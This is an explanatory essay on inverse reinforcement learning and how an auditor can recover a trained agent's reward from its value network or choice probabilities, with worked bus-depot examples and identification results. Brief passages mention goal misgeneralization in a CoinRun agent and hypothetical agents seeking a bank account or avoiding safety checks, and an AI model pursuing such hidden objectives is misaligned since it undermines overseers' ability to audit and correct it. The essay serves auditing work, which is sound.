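# Recovering a learned agent's objective from its value function

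## Rewards, value functions and what an auditor can see

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions, a reward function scores each one, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that its later actions earn a higher total. The reward function is part of the training process. Training usually produces a neural network that assigns probabilities to actions, and sometimes another that estimates how much reward lies ahead. Neither network has a place where an overseer could look up the reward. Someone who receives the agent and wants to know what it is optimizing has to work backwards from its choices or estimates to rewards that would explain them.

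Machine-learning researchers call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. Economists study a version called dynamic discrete choice, in which they infer people's preferences from repeated choices among a few actions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and finds that they developed nearly the same mathematics after starting independently.

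### The objects and the two Bellman equations

Both fields describe the agent's situation with the same elements. A state s includes everything about the present that affects what happens next. In each state the agent picks an action a and receives an immediate payoff, given by the reward function r(s,a). The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state s' after that action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of each step's payoff relative to the one before. The agent's policy, π(a|s), gives its probability of taking each action in each state. Economists call these choice probabilities.

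Two further quantities summarize the future. The state value V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onward, and the action value Q(s,a) is the same sum when the agent takes action a first. For an agent that always acts optimally, the ordinary Bellman equation ties them to the reward:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')]

V(s) = the largest Q(s,a) over the available actions

An action is worth its immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state, and a state is worth as much as its best action. For a given reward function, discount factor and set of transition probabilities, exactly one value function V satisfies these conditions. The difficulty lies in recovering the rewards from the values.

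Engine replacement in buses has been a standard test problem in this field since John Rust's 1987 study, and a small version with invented numbers shows how reward differs from value. A bus with a new engine earns 11 in a period and ends it with a worn engine. If the engine is worn, the manager can keep it, which earns 0 and leaves it worn, or replace it, which earns −8 and provides a new engine for the next period. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the Bellman equation gives a new engine the value 20 and a worn one the value 10. In the worn state, replacing has an action value of −8 + 0.9 × 20 = 10, and keeping has 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Replacing is therefore the better action, although its immediate reward is much lower. Someone who inferred from this choice that the manager likes expensive repairs would be confusing the action value Q with the immediate reward r. Most of the trouble in this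 subject arises because behaviour reflects Q.

The values above belong to an optimal agent. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) also defines values for an arbitrary policy, where V(s) is the average of the action values under that policy instead of their maximum. The distinction matters to an auditor because many training methods produce a network that estimates the value of the agent's current policy, which may be some way from optimal.

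An agent that obeys the ordinary equation takes its single best action every time, barring ties. That is awkward for inference. A manager who always replaces worn engines reveals that replacing has the higher Q and gives no hint of the margin. Real people in the same recorded state also make different choices, which the ordinary model cannot explain at all. Both literatures therefore work mostly with a smoothed version, the soft Bellman equation. Q keeps its definition, and the maximum gives way to

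V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/τ), summing over the available actions,

with choice probabilities π(a|s) proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ). A state is now worth a smoothed maximum of its action values, and the agent takes better actions more often without ever ruling out the worse ones. The number τ sets how random the choices are. As it shrinks towards zero the ordinary equation returns; as it grows the agent approaches choosing at random.

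With τ = 1, the depot manager replaces a worn engine about 70% of the time. The action values become roughly 11.5 for replacing and 10.7 for keeping, and the worn state is worth 11.9, which is higher than either action value. The two literatures explain this surplus differently.

### Taste shocks and a bonus for randomness

In the economists' account, each action in each period carries an extra payoff, called a taste shock, that the manager sees and the analyst does not. For example, a mechanic happens to be free today, or a spare part is late. The manager takes whichever action is best once these shocks are counted, and only looks random to the analyst. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the formulas above follow exactly. The manager tends to replace engines on days when replacing is unusually convenient, so the shock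 attached to the chosen action is positive on average, and this average is the surplus. In the worn state, the action values weighted by how often the manager takes each action come to about 11.3, and the remaining 0.6 of the state's value is the expected shock.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the machine-learning counterpart, has no hidden shocks. Its agent actually randomizes, because its objective includes a bonus of τ times the entropy of its choice probabilities. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the actions. For a 70/30 split it is about 0.6, the same number.

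The match holds in general. *Learning Large-Scale Dynamic Discrete Choice Models of Spatio-Temporal Preferences* (Ermon and colleagues, 2015) studies how herders in Ethiopia move their animals and proves that the economists' models generalize the maximum-entropy one. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) calls the equivalence a folk theorem and credits that study with first noticing it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the full conditions: the Gumbel shocks have mean zero and unit scale, and the entropy bonus has weight 1. Under those conditions, the same reward and discount factor yield the same Q, the same policy and the same distribution of observable histories, so no one can distinguish the two models from a record of states and actions. Shocks with a nonzero mean only shift every Q by a constant,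 which does not change the choices.

Rawat and Rust are sceptical that the entropy interpretation describes people, since it is unclear why anyone should care how random their own decisions are. This objection has less force for artificial agents, because developers do add entropy terms to training objectives, chiefly to keep the agent exploring. For an agent trained that way, the entropy bonus was literally part of what the algorithm maximized.

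Economists and machine-learning researchers tend to want the reward for different purposes. Rawat and Rust cite a study of Denmark, which taxes new cars very heavily and has seldom varied the tax. The economists estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what owners would do under rates that nobody had observed. A reward that only reproduced existing behaviour would have been no use to them. Machine-learning researchers more often want a reward that trains a capable agent. Google, for example, inferred a route-preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million map trips and improved its route quality by 16–24%. Kang and colleagues note that any reward compatible with the data may be enough for that purpose. An auditor's needs are closer to the economists', because the worry about an agent is usually how it will behave in circumstances that have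 not come up yet.

### Identification

Whether the reward can be recovered is a question of identification, which comes before questions about sample size or algorithms. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) defines an unknown quantity as identified if the model's assumptions, together with everything that unlimited data of the available kind would reveal, leave only one value it could have. Two values compatible with the same knowable facts are called observationally equivalent, and the quantity is not identified if two different values are equivalent in this sense.

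Suppose a scale can only weigh two parcels together. Repeated weighing can measure their total as precisely as anyone likes, but it cannot determine the weight of either parcel. That requires either a different kind of data, such as the weight of one parcel alone, or an assumption, such as that the parcels are equally heavy. But the assumption gives an answer even if it is false, and weighing the parcels together cannot show whether it is true.

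Data can narrow down unknowns even when it cannot determine them exactly. If the parcels weigh 10 kilograms in total and weights cannot be negative, each parcel weighs between 0 and 10 kilograms. Lewbel calls such a quantity set identified. Some questions also have definite answers even when the underlying unknowns do not. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in the economics dictionary entry *identification*, call a function of the unknowns identified if it takes the same value at all observationally equivalent possibilities. The average weight of the parcels meets this definition. This is hopeful for an auditor, who may be able to identify a particular prediction about an agent's behaviour even if the agent's reward cannot be identified.

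Lewbel also insists that identification always requires a model, even in a clean experiment. Here the model includes the assumption that the agent's choices follow one of the Bellman equations, and usually that the discount factor and transition probabilities are known.

### Four levels of access

How precisely an auditor can identify an agent's reward function depends on the evidence available. Skalse and colleagues provide a useful way to order kinds of evidence. They treat each kind as something computed from the reward function and ask which reward functions would have produced the same evidence. An agent's values follow from its reward, its choice probabilities from its values, and its recorded actions from its choice probabilities. Each step can lose information about the reward but can't restore it, so evidence from a later step leaves at least as much ambiguity about the reward as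 evidence from an earlier one.

At minimum, an auditor has *observed actions*, a log of which states the agent met and what it did in them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that the share of visits to a state on which the agent takes an action converges to its true choice probability, provided the state keeps recurring. Convergence can be slow: after a hundred decisions about worn engines, an estimate of the depot manager's 70% would still have a standard error of about five percentage points. Rare actions need far longer logs, and no log shows what the agent would do in states it never reached.

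*Exact choice probabilities* remove the sampling error and let the auditor query states of their own choosing. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next fragment of text, and some interfaces return the log-probabilities of these choices. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a classification for outside testers in which log-probabilities count as grey-box access, one step above the black-box access of sending queries and reading outputs. Developers have a reason to withhold them, since an outsider can use them to work out details of a model's size and architecture. They help identify the reward less than one might expect, because an auditor could estimate the same probabilities from a long enough log in states that the agent visits often, and Cao and colleagues prove that even perfect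 knowledge of them leaves the reward undetermined.

*The value network* adds the agent's estimates of V or Q. These are evidence of how much future reward the agent expects, which choice probabilities alone don't determine. Cao and colleagues show that the policy and the value function together determine the reward, which can be recovered by solving the soft Bellman equation for it. Access to a deployed model's weights, which Charnock and colleagues class as white-box, does not guarantee access to the value network. Many developers train the value network as a separate model and don't need it after training, so an auditor may have to request it specifically, before the developer deletes it.

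*The original reward model* is the network or program that scored the agent during training. An auditor who has it can test cases on the reward directly instead of inferring the reward. It is separate from the agent, and the nearest category in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, training data and internal evaluation results. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes such access as highly limited at present, and says third-party access in general is often no more than black-box, at the developer's discretion. Most outside auditors of frontier systems therefore work from observed actions, the weakest of the four kinds of evidence.

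### Three things called "the objective"

Having the reward model is enough for an auditor only if the agent's values are the ones its training reward implies. The word "objective" tends to hide this assumption, because people use it for at least three things.

One is the reward used in training, the scores that the developer's code actually handed out. It is a fact about the agent's history.

Another is the reward implied by the agent's values, which is the reward function that makes its current V and Q satisfy the Bellman equation. If training were perfect, this would be the same as the training reward, but training seldom is. Suppose the depot's agent has learned an action value for replacement that is too high by 1, but a correct value for a new engine. Its values then imply a reward of −7 for replacing an engine, although the training reward was always −8. The agent behaves as though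 engines were cheaper than they are, and inspecting the training code would not reveal this.

The remaining sense is what the agent would pursue in new conditions. Suppose the depot's supplier starts sending engines that arrive already worn, so replacing an engine costs 8 and gains nothing. An agent that kept its reward and recomputed its values would replace an engine about once in 3,000 decisions. An agent that was a fixed table of choice probabilities would still replace engines 70% of the time. The two agents were indistinguishable before the worn engines began arriving. It is an empirical question which of them a given neural network resembles, and some researchers doubt that such networks have objectives that persist when conditions change.

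Identification theory directly concerns the implied reward. It applies to the training reward only to the extent that training succeeded, and it bears less directly on behaviour in new conditions. Cao and colleagues argue that valid predictions in a changed environment require the specific reward the agent faces, since a reward that merely fits present behaviour may fail there. Rawat and Rust similarly argue that reward functions that are observationally equivalent under the old transition probabilities can imply different behaviour under new ones. Having the right reward still does not show that the agent will replan when the world changes. That is a further assumption about the agent, which no amount of data from the old conditions can test.

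## Computing the reward from a known value function

An auditor who can read the agent's value network is in the best position short of holding the reward model itself. If the network estimates Q, recovering the reward takes one subtraction. Rearranging the ordinary Bellman equation gives

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[max Q(s',a')].

The maximum runs over the actions a' available in the next state s'.

In the bus depot example, subtracting the discounted value of the next state from each action value recovers the original rewards. Replacing a worn engine has an action value of 10 and leads to a new engine, which has a value of 20, so its reward is 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −8. Keeping the worn engine has an action value of 9 and leads to a state with a value of 10, so its reward is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Running a new engine has an action value of 20 and wears it out, so its reward is 20 − 0.9 × 10 = 11.

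If the values obey the soft Bellman equation, the smoothed maximum takes the place of the ordinary one:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[τ log Σ exp(Q(s',a')/τ)].

The auditor has to know which equation applies. For the manager who replaces engines 70% of the time, the ordinary formula would give keeping a worn engine a reward of about 0.33 instead of 0, because the best action value in the worn state is 11.5 while the state's value is 11.9. Kang shows that, with τ = 1, the smoothed maximum exceeds the ordinary one by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. This limit is 0.7 for two actions and 11.5 for a language model choosing among 100,000 fragments of text. If the network instead estimates the value of the agent's current policy, the auditor also needs that policy, because the term to subtract is then an average over the actions the policy would take next.

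These formulas give a unique reward for a full Q, given the transition probabilities and γ. Each reward function also has exactly one Q. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021), a paper on imitating experts, proves this one-to-one correspondence for the soft values of any fixed policy. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) writes the ordinary version as r = (I − γP)Q, where I is the identity matrix and P contains the probabilities of moving from each state-action pair to each possible next pair under the policy. The matrix I − γP is invertible when γ is below 1, so this correspondence is also one-to-one.

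### What V leaves open

Many developers train a network only for V, because a separate policy network chooses the actions. V has one number per state, whereas the reward has one for every action in every state.

If the agent is optimal and the auditor knows its policy, any action the agent takes has a Q-value equal to V(s), so its reward is exactly V(s) − γE[V(s')]. An action it never takes has a Q-value no higher than V(s), so the same expression gives only an upper limit on its reward. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) uses this result for tasks of fixed length, where every compatible reward equals the expression above minus some non-negative amount for each action the agent avoids. In the depot, V gives a reward of exactly −8 for replacing a worn engine, but only an upper limit of 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 for keeping it.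 The true reward for keeping it is 0, but −1,000 would also be consistent with V. An auditor may care most about actions the agent has so far avoided, such as switching off a safety check, but V gives only an upper limit on their rewards.

A soft agent reveals more because it takes every action with nonzero probability. These probabilities give the missing differences through Q(s,a) = V(s) + τ log π(a|s). The depot manager keeps a worn engine about 30% of the time, so the action value of keeping it is 11.9 + log 0.3, or about 10.7. The auditor can then invert Q as before.

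V gives the least information about the reward when it belongs to a policy that need not be optimal in either sense. Rawat and Rust write the value of a policy as the solution of a linear system whose only reward term is the reward the policy collects. If the policy randomizes, solving that system for the reward gives only the average in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. For example, if a depot replaces worn engines on a coin toss and its V implies an average reward of −4 in the worn state, the rewards could be −8 for replacing and 0 for keeping, −4 for each, or any other pair that averages −4. A developer who saved only this kind of value network therefore has much less evidence about the reward than one who saved Q.

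### Next states and their probabilities

Even a full Q does not fully determine the reward if the reward depends on the next state. Suppose one replacement engine in ten arrives faulty. A depot that pays 8 for every engine has the same Q as one that pays 7 for a sound engine and 17 for a faulty one, since both average 8. Skalse and colleagues prove that Q determines the reward up to exactly those redistributions among next states that preserve the average. They prove this for optimal values, soft values and the values of a given policy.

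The distinction has no effect until the transitions change. If half the engines start arriving faulty, the average reward is still 8 at one depot but 12 at the other. Skalse and colleagues show that wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward that fits the old Q perfectly can have any expected value under the new ones. Their result requires that the reward be allowed to vary with the next state, so the problem disappears if the auditor knows that the reward depends only on the current state and action.

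The inversion also requires the right transition probabilities. An auditor who wrongly believed that replacement produces a new engine only half the time would compute 10 − 0.9 × 15 = −3.5 instead of −8, and could not detect the error from Q. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, study the reverse problem, in which the rewards are known and the transitions are not. In a maze with a single goal, the value of a square depends only on its distance from the goal, so an auditor cannot tell from Q which of two equally distant squares a move leads to. Training the agent on more goals removes such ties. In the researchers' grid-world tests, one goal was enough to recover deterministic transitions almost perfectly, but a version with random teleporting required 20. These tests all used known rewards, so they don't show how to recover both the rewards and the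 transitions from a single Q.

### Using recorded transitions

An auditor who lacks a transition model can use a record of what happened after each action. If action a led from s to s', then Q(s,a) − γV(s') is a noisy estimate of the reward. The average of these estimates over many steps that take a from s is correct, because the formula depends only on the average value of the next state. The auditor can therefore fit a reward network to the estimates by ordinary regression.

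Kang shows that the expected squared error on single samples equals the true squared error plus γ² times the variance of the next state's value. Suppose a replacement engine is equally likely to arrive new, worth 20, or already worn, worth 10. The variance is 25, so with γ = 0.9 even the correct reward would have a mean squared error of 0.81 × 25, or about 20, and more data would not reduce it.

If Q is frozen and only the reward varies, the extra term is a constant and the regression still finds the correct reward. If the auditor also adjusts Q, perhaps to repair an inaccurate network, the term changes with Q. Minimizing the error then favours value functions that make next states look more alike than they are, and can move Q away from correct values. An auditor who judges a proposed reward by its squared error will also mistake randomness in the environment for a poor fit.

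The standard remedy, which *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces to Baird (1995), is to draw two independent next states from the same starting point and multiply the two errors instead of squaring one. This requires a simulator or some way to return to the earlier state. Logs of past behaviour seldom provide either, but a developer who kept the training environment could provide both. *Full Gradient DQN Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that deterministic systems need no second sample. A language model that only writes text is deterministic in this sense, since its next state is the old text plus the token it chose. When it calls tools or talks to a user, the replies make the next state random.

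### How errors in the values reach the reward

No network estimates values exactly. Write Δ for the amount by which Q is too high. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show that the two sides of the Bellman equation then differ by

Δ(s,a) − γE[Δ(s',a')].

They call this difference the Bellman error and examine how well it indicates the accuracy of the values. For an auditor, the Bellman error is the error in the recovered reward.

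Suppose rewards never exceed 1 and γ is 0.99. An agent that earned 1 at every step would have a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so values can reach 100, and an error of 1% of that maximum is 1. If Q is 1 too high for the current action and 1 too low in the next state, the recovered reward is too high by 1 + 0.99 = 1.99. That is about twice the largest possible reward, even though most engineers would consider the network very accurate. The bounds that Fujimoto and colleagues derive imply that value errors of this size cannot make the recovered reward wrong by more than 1.99.

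The error in the recovered reward depends as much on the pattern of the errors in Q as on their size. A Q that is 1 too high everywhere shifts every recovered reward by only 0.01, because the errors nearly cancel. If each error is instead +1 or −1 at random and every action has a single next state, the recovered reward is off by 1.99 half the time and by 0.01 the other half, which averages to 1.

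Fujimoto and colleagues found the same mismatch between Bellman error and value accuracy in standard benchmark tasks. Networks trained to minimize the Bellman error directly had lower Bellman errors than networks trained by an iterative method, but their values were less accurate. An auditor would therefore have reconstructed the training reward better from the networks with the less accurate values. Evidence that a developer's value network predicts returns well is not evidence that the network will yield a good reward.

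An error in γ has a similar effect. Using 0.98 when the agent was trained with 0.99 adds 0.01 times the expected value of the next state to every recovered reward. This addition can be as much as 1 and is largest for actions that lead to valuable states, so steps that were only a means to later reward appear rewarding in themselves. Developers can normally look up γ, which is much easier than inferring it from behaviour.

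Rarely visited states are a worse problem, because training does little to correct their values. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states, the first leading to the second, and no reward anywhere. Suppose the network correctly values the first state at 0, but the agent never saw what follows the second, and the network values it at −10. With γ = 0.99, the auditor would recover a reward of 9.9 in the first state, where the true reward is 0. If the network valued the first state at −9.9, the recovered reward would be correct, although both values would be wrong. An error in a rarely visited state spreads to the recovered reward of every action that leads there. Since a competent agent seldom takes actions it considers bad, the recovered reward is likely to be least reliable for those actions and their consequences.

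### Every set of values fits some reward

The inversion formula always returns a reward. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives the argument for ordinary optimal values. Any continuous function Q satisfies, by construction, the Bellman equation for the reward that the formula above computes from it. That equation has only one solution, so Q is the optimal value function for that reward.

For example, the depot's table could hold arbitrary values of 3 for running a new engine, −2 for replacing a worn one and 5 for keeping it. The formula then returns rewards of −1.5, −4.7 and 0.5, and an agent that optimized those rewards perfectly would have exactly these values, even though no training produced them. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) likewise proves that the scores from which a language model computes its choice probabilities always form an optimal soft Q for some reward. This also holds for a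 model with random weights, so the result is not evidence that a trained model has a goal.

An auditor can learn more by comparing the recovered reward with independent information about the training reward. If the developer has disclosed the training reward, the difference between the two shows where the values depart from what the training reward implies. If the developer has disclosed only that every training reward lay between 0 and 1, a recovered reward of 7 still means that the value network is wrong somewhere or that the auditor has used the wrong γ or transitions.

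The policy may not follow the value network. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. In tests that separated the coin from the end of the level, the value network assigned high value to reaching the end wall, while the policy simply moved right. A reward computed from that value network would have favored reaching the wall, which the developers had not rewarded and the policy did not pursue.

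### What the numbers in the network measure

The inversion recovers the reward that the training algorithm used, which may differ from the one the developer wrote down. Training code often clips rewards to a fixed range to keep learning stable. If it clips at 1, gains of 5 and 500 both become 1, and no calculation on the values can recover the difference. Rescaling is easier to undo if the developer recorded the factor, but many systems update the factor during training, so the network's values mix several scales. Some systems also subtract the average reward. This is harmless in a task that never ends, but it can change what the agent should do in a task that can end. An agent that earns 0.4 per step has a reason to continue, but if the code subtracts 0.5 from every reward, the agent has a reason to finish as soon as possible.

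Everything so far assumes that the level of Q means something, so that a value of 10 is an estimate of 10 units of future reward. That is a fair assumption for a network trained to predict the rewards it received. Other networks learn only how the actions in a state compare with one another. For them, adding any number b(s) to every action value in state s changes nothing that training measured. The inversion still runs, but it returns

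r(s,a) + b(s) − γE[b(s')],

which is the true reward plus an arbitrary potential-shaping term. Adding 5 to both action values of a worn engine leaves the depot's choices unchanged, yet the recovered rewards become −3 for replacing, 0.5 for keeping and 6.5 for running a new engine, instead of −8, 0 and 11. Keeping a worn engine now appears to be worth something in itself.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same distinction formally. A Q-function determines the reward except for how it is spread over next states, whereas an advantage function, Q(s,a) − V(s), also leaves potential shaping undetermined. The level of a language model's output scores is arbitrary too, since adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that adding any function of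 the state to the logarithm of a soft policy gives a valid Q-function with its own matching reward.

An offset that is the same in every state does far less damage. Rawat and Rust describe a training method that ignores the overall level of V to learn its shape more accurately. If V ends up 50 units too high everywhere and γ is 0.99, every recovered reward shifts by 0.5, so comparisons across actions and states stay the same. Offsets that vary from state to state distort those comparisons, and the auditor has to estimate these offsets from another source.

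Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had to do this for simulated mazes and robotic manipulation tasks in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*. They train a Q-network on how the probability of an expert's action changes as the action varies slightly, and prove that this leaves an unknown offset in each state's Q-values. A second network estimates the offsets. In states where the task is over, the true value is zero by definition, which gives real information about the offset. In other states, the method favours small offsets and small implied rewards, which is an assumption.

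The recovered rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true rewards across six tasks, compared with 0.69 for the best competing method. Removing the offset network made performance worse. These results show that a preference for small rewards suited these benchmarks, but not that the rewards were right in absolute terms, because correlation ignores differences in overall scale and level. The Q-network provides no evidence about whether the same preference would suit another agent, because every choice of offsets fits the network's training data equally well.

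## What choice probabilities reveal about values and rewards

An auditor without access to the agent's value network has to work from the agent's choice probabilities. Suppose the auditor knows these exactly, also knows the discount factor and transition probabilities, and correctly assumes that the agent follows the soft Bellman equation with τ = 1. Few real audits would start with this much information, but even then the reward is determined only up to one unknown number per state.

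### Differences in value within a state

A soft agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)). In the ratio of two actions' probabilities in the same state, the constant of proportionality cancels, and taking logarithms gives

Q(s,a) − Q(s,a') = log(π(a|s)/π(a'|s)).

The depot manager replaces a worn engine about 70% of the time and keeps it about 30%. The natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3 is about 0.85, close to the 0.8 gap between the value of replacing the engine (11.5) and the value of keeping it (10.7).

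Economists call this step the Hotz–Miller inversion. Hotz and Miller (1993) proved a more general version in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*. The Gumbel distribution makes the formula short, but for any known distribution of taste shocks with a density, the choice probabilities in a state determine the differences between its action values.

Hotz and Miller wanted to reduce computation. Economists estimating a dynamic model had to solve the whole decision problem again for each set of preferences they tried, and inferring differences in value from observed choices let them avoid this. Hotz and Miller used the method to study married couples' decisions about contraception. Sharma, Kitani and Groeger (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities*, brought it into machine learning and recovered rewards up to five times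 faster than a maximum-entropy method, without losing quality. Both papers assume that the reward has a particular form with parameters to estimate, which helps to choose among the rewards that fit the data. The inversion alone cannot do this.

The inversion only compares actions within a state. It doesn't determine the level of each state's action values, so the choices don't show whether the manager would rather have a new engine or a worn one.

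### One free number for each state

Suppose an agent has K actions in each of X states, so an auditor must find KX rewards. The K probabilities in a state must sum to 1, so only K − 1 of them are independent. The policy therefore supplies (K − 1)X independent numbers, X fewer than the auditor needs. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches the same count for an auditor who observes a single expert.

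The missing numbers are the state values. For a soft agent, Q(s,a) = V(s) + log π(a|s), so the Bellman equation becomes

r(s,a) = V(s) + log π(a|s) − γE[V(s')].

This formula gives the reward when V is known. An auditor who doesn't know V can insert any numbers for it, and Cao and colleagues prove that each choice of V gives exactly one reward function under which the agent has those values and the observed policy. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank* (2025) states a version of this result for tasks of fixed length, where the auditor can choose a separate value for each state at each step before the end.

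In a small example, an agent moves between two states, A and B. In each state, it can stay or switch to the other. It switches with probability 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. There are four unknown rewards, one for each action in each state, but only two independent probabilities, so the values of A and B are undetermined.

If both states have the value 10, the reward for switching in A is 10 + log 0.8 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.777. If B has the value 12 instead, the same reward is 10 + log 0.8 − 0.9 × 12 = −1.023. The full set of rewards is:

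| State and action | Reward if A and B are both worth 10 | Reward if A is worth 10 and B is worth 12 |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −0.609 | −0.609 |
| A, switch | 0.777 | −1.023 |
| B, stay | 0.307 | 0.507 |
| B, switch | 0.307 | 2.307 |

If the states are equally valuable, the agent gains nothing from being in B and leaves A because it likes switching. If B is worth 12, switching has a lower immediate reward than staying, and the agent accepts the loss to reach B, where both actions have higher rewards than either action in A. These explanations attribute very different goals to the agent, and they differ even on which action in A has the higher immediate reward. They imply the same behaviour, so no log of that behaviour, however long, could distinguish them. The difference would matter greatly to an auditor if being in B gave the agent access to a company's bank account.

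Choice probabilities do determine some differences between rewards. If two actions in a state lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, their γE[V(s')] terms are equal, and the difference between their rewards is the log ratio of their choice probabilities. For example, if a depot manager can buy identical engines from two suppliers, how often the manager chooses each one shows which supplier the manager prefers and by how much. The ambiguity remains for actions with different consequences, which are usually the ones an auditor cares about.

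### Potential shaping

The two reward functions in the table differ by potential shaping, which adds γE[h(s')] − h(s) to the reward for some function h of the state. Here h is 0 in A and −2 in B. The reward for switching in A therefore changes by 0.9 × (−2) − 0 = −1.8, from 0.777 to −1.023. The reward for staying in B changes by 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2.

A short proof shows that shaping never changes a soft agent's choices. Start with a reward r and its values Q and V, shape the reward with any h, and try Q(s,a) − h(s) as the new action values. Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the state value becomes V(s) − h(s). The right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation for the shaped reward is then

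r(s,a) + γE[h(s')] − h(s) + γE[V(s') − h(s')] = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − h(s) = Q(s,a) − h(s).

The terms in h(s') cancel, so the trial values satisfy the equation. The equation has only one solution, so the trial values are correct. Subtracting the same number from every action value in a state does not change the choice probabilities.

Adding up the extra rewards over time shows the same thing. Each step subtracts h of the state the agent leaves and adds the discounted h of the state it enters. The next step subtracts that same amount, so the terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −h of the starting state, which no action can affect.

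The converse also holds. Suppose two rewards, r₁ and r₂, lead to the same policy under the same discount factor and transition probabilities, and have state values V₁ and V₂. Writing both rewards with the formula from the previous section and subtracting removes the log π term, which they share:

r₂(s,a) − r₁(s,a) = V₂(s) − V₁(s) − γE[V₂(s') − V₁(s')].

This is potential shaping with h = V₁ − V₂. So for a soft agent in a known environment, two rewards are observationally equivalent exactly when they differ by potential shaping.

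Economists and computer scientists arrived at this formula for different reasons. John Rust published his version in 1994 as a negative result about estimating preferences; *Identifying the Discount Factor* (Abbring and Daljord, 2016) cites it as Lemma 3.3 of his handbook chapter. *Inverse Problems and Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Structural Models* (Rust, 2003) derives it from the Hotz–Miller inversion. Choices determine action values only up to an arbitrary function of the state, so the reward recovered through the Bellman equation also depends on that function.

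Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, looked for rewards that a developer could safely add during training. Added rewards can speed up learning, but badly chosen ones teach the agent the wrong behaviour. They proved that potential shaping preserves an ordinary agent's optimal policies, and that any other added reward might not, unless the developer knows more about the environment. *Reward Shaping*, an online chapter, credits Porteus (1975) with an earlier form of the result and notes that the converse in Ng and colleagues relies on an assumption about the transitions. Potential shaping is safe even for a developer who doesn't know the environment, but an auditor who studies an ordinary agent in one known environment faces more ambiguity, because other changes to the reward may also preserve the optimal policies there.

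Watching the agent learn may not resolve the ambiguity. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compares a learner that receives shaped rewards with one that receives the original rewards but starts with its Q-values shifted by the potential. The two make the same updates throughout training, and under a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. An auditor with a record of every action since training began would therefore still need to know the initial Q-values to tell them apart.

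### The log-probability reward

The simplest choice for the unknown values is zero in every state. The formula then reduces to

r(s,a) = log π(a|s).

For the agent that moves between A and B, this gives −1.609 for staying in A, −0.223 for switching there, and −0.693 for either action in B. Rawat and Rust call it a "trivial estimator" of the reward and note that it fits the observed behaviour perfectly. If the action values are the log-probabilities, their exponentials are the probabilities, which sum to 1. Each state's value is the logarithm of that sum, which is 0, as assumed.

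Shaping the true reward with h = V also gives the log-probability reward. This reward equals the true advantage Q(s,a) − V(s), so it combines an action's immediate payoff with everything the action leads to. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a reward is compatible with a policy if and only if it equals the log-probability reward plus a potential-shaping term.

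Because every state has a value of zero, the future doesn't affect the agent's decisions. The log-probability reward therefore fits the agent's choices under any discount factor and transition probabilities. An agent with this reward behaves exactly like one that follows a fixed table of choice probabilities, so even an agent that never replans counts as optimizing some reward.

Accurate prediction of the agent's choices in the same environment is weak evidence for a recovered reward. If an auditor ranked methods by how well their rewards reproduced those choices, none could beat simply using the log-probabilities of the choices as the reward, which requires no theory of the agent's aims.

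### What an auditor must fix first

The count of one free number per state assumed that the discount factor and the shock distribution were known. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) analyze the case where an economist doesn't know them either. Their model has two periods. In the first, each action has an unknown payoff in each state. They treat the value of each action in the second period, which includes anything that happens later, as also unknown. They say the argument extends easily to any finite number of periods.

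The economist sees choices and states in both periods. Magnac and Thesmar assume that taste shocks add to the payoffs, that shocks in different periods are independent given the observed state and action, and that people have correct expectations about what follows their actions. Under the last assumption, people used the transition probabilities in the data when they made their decisions.

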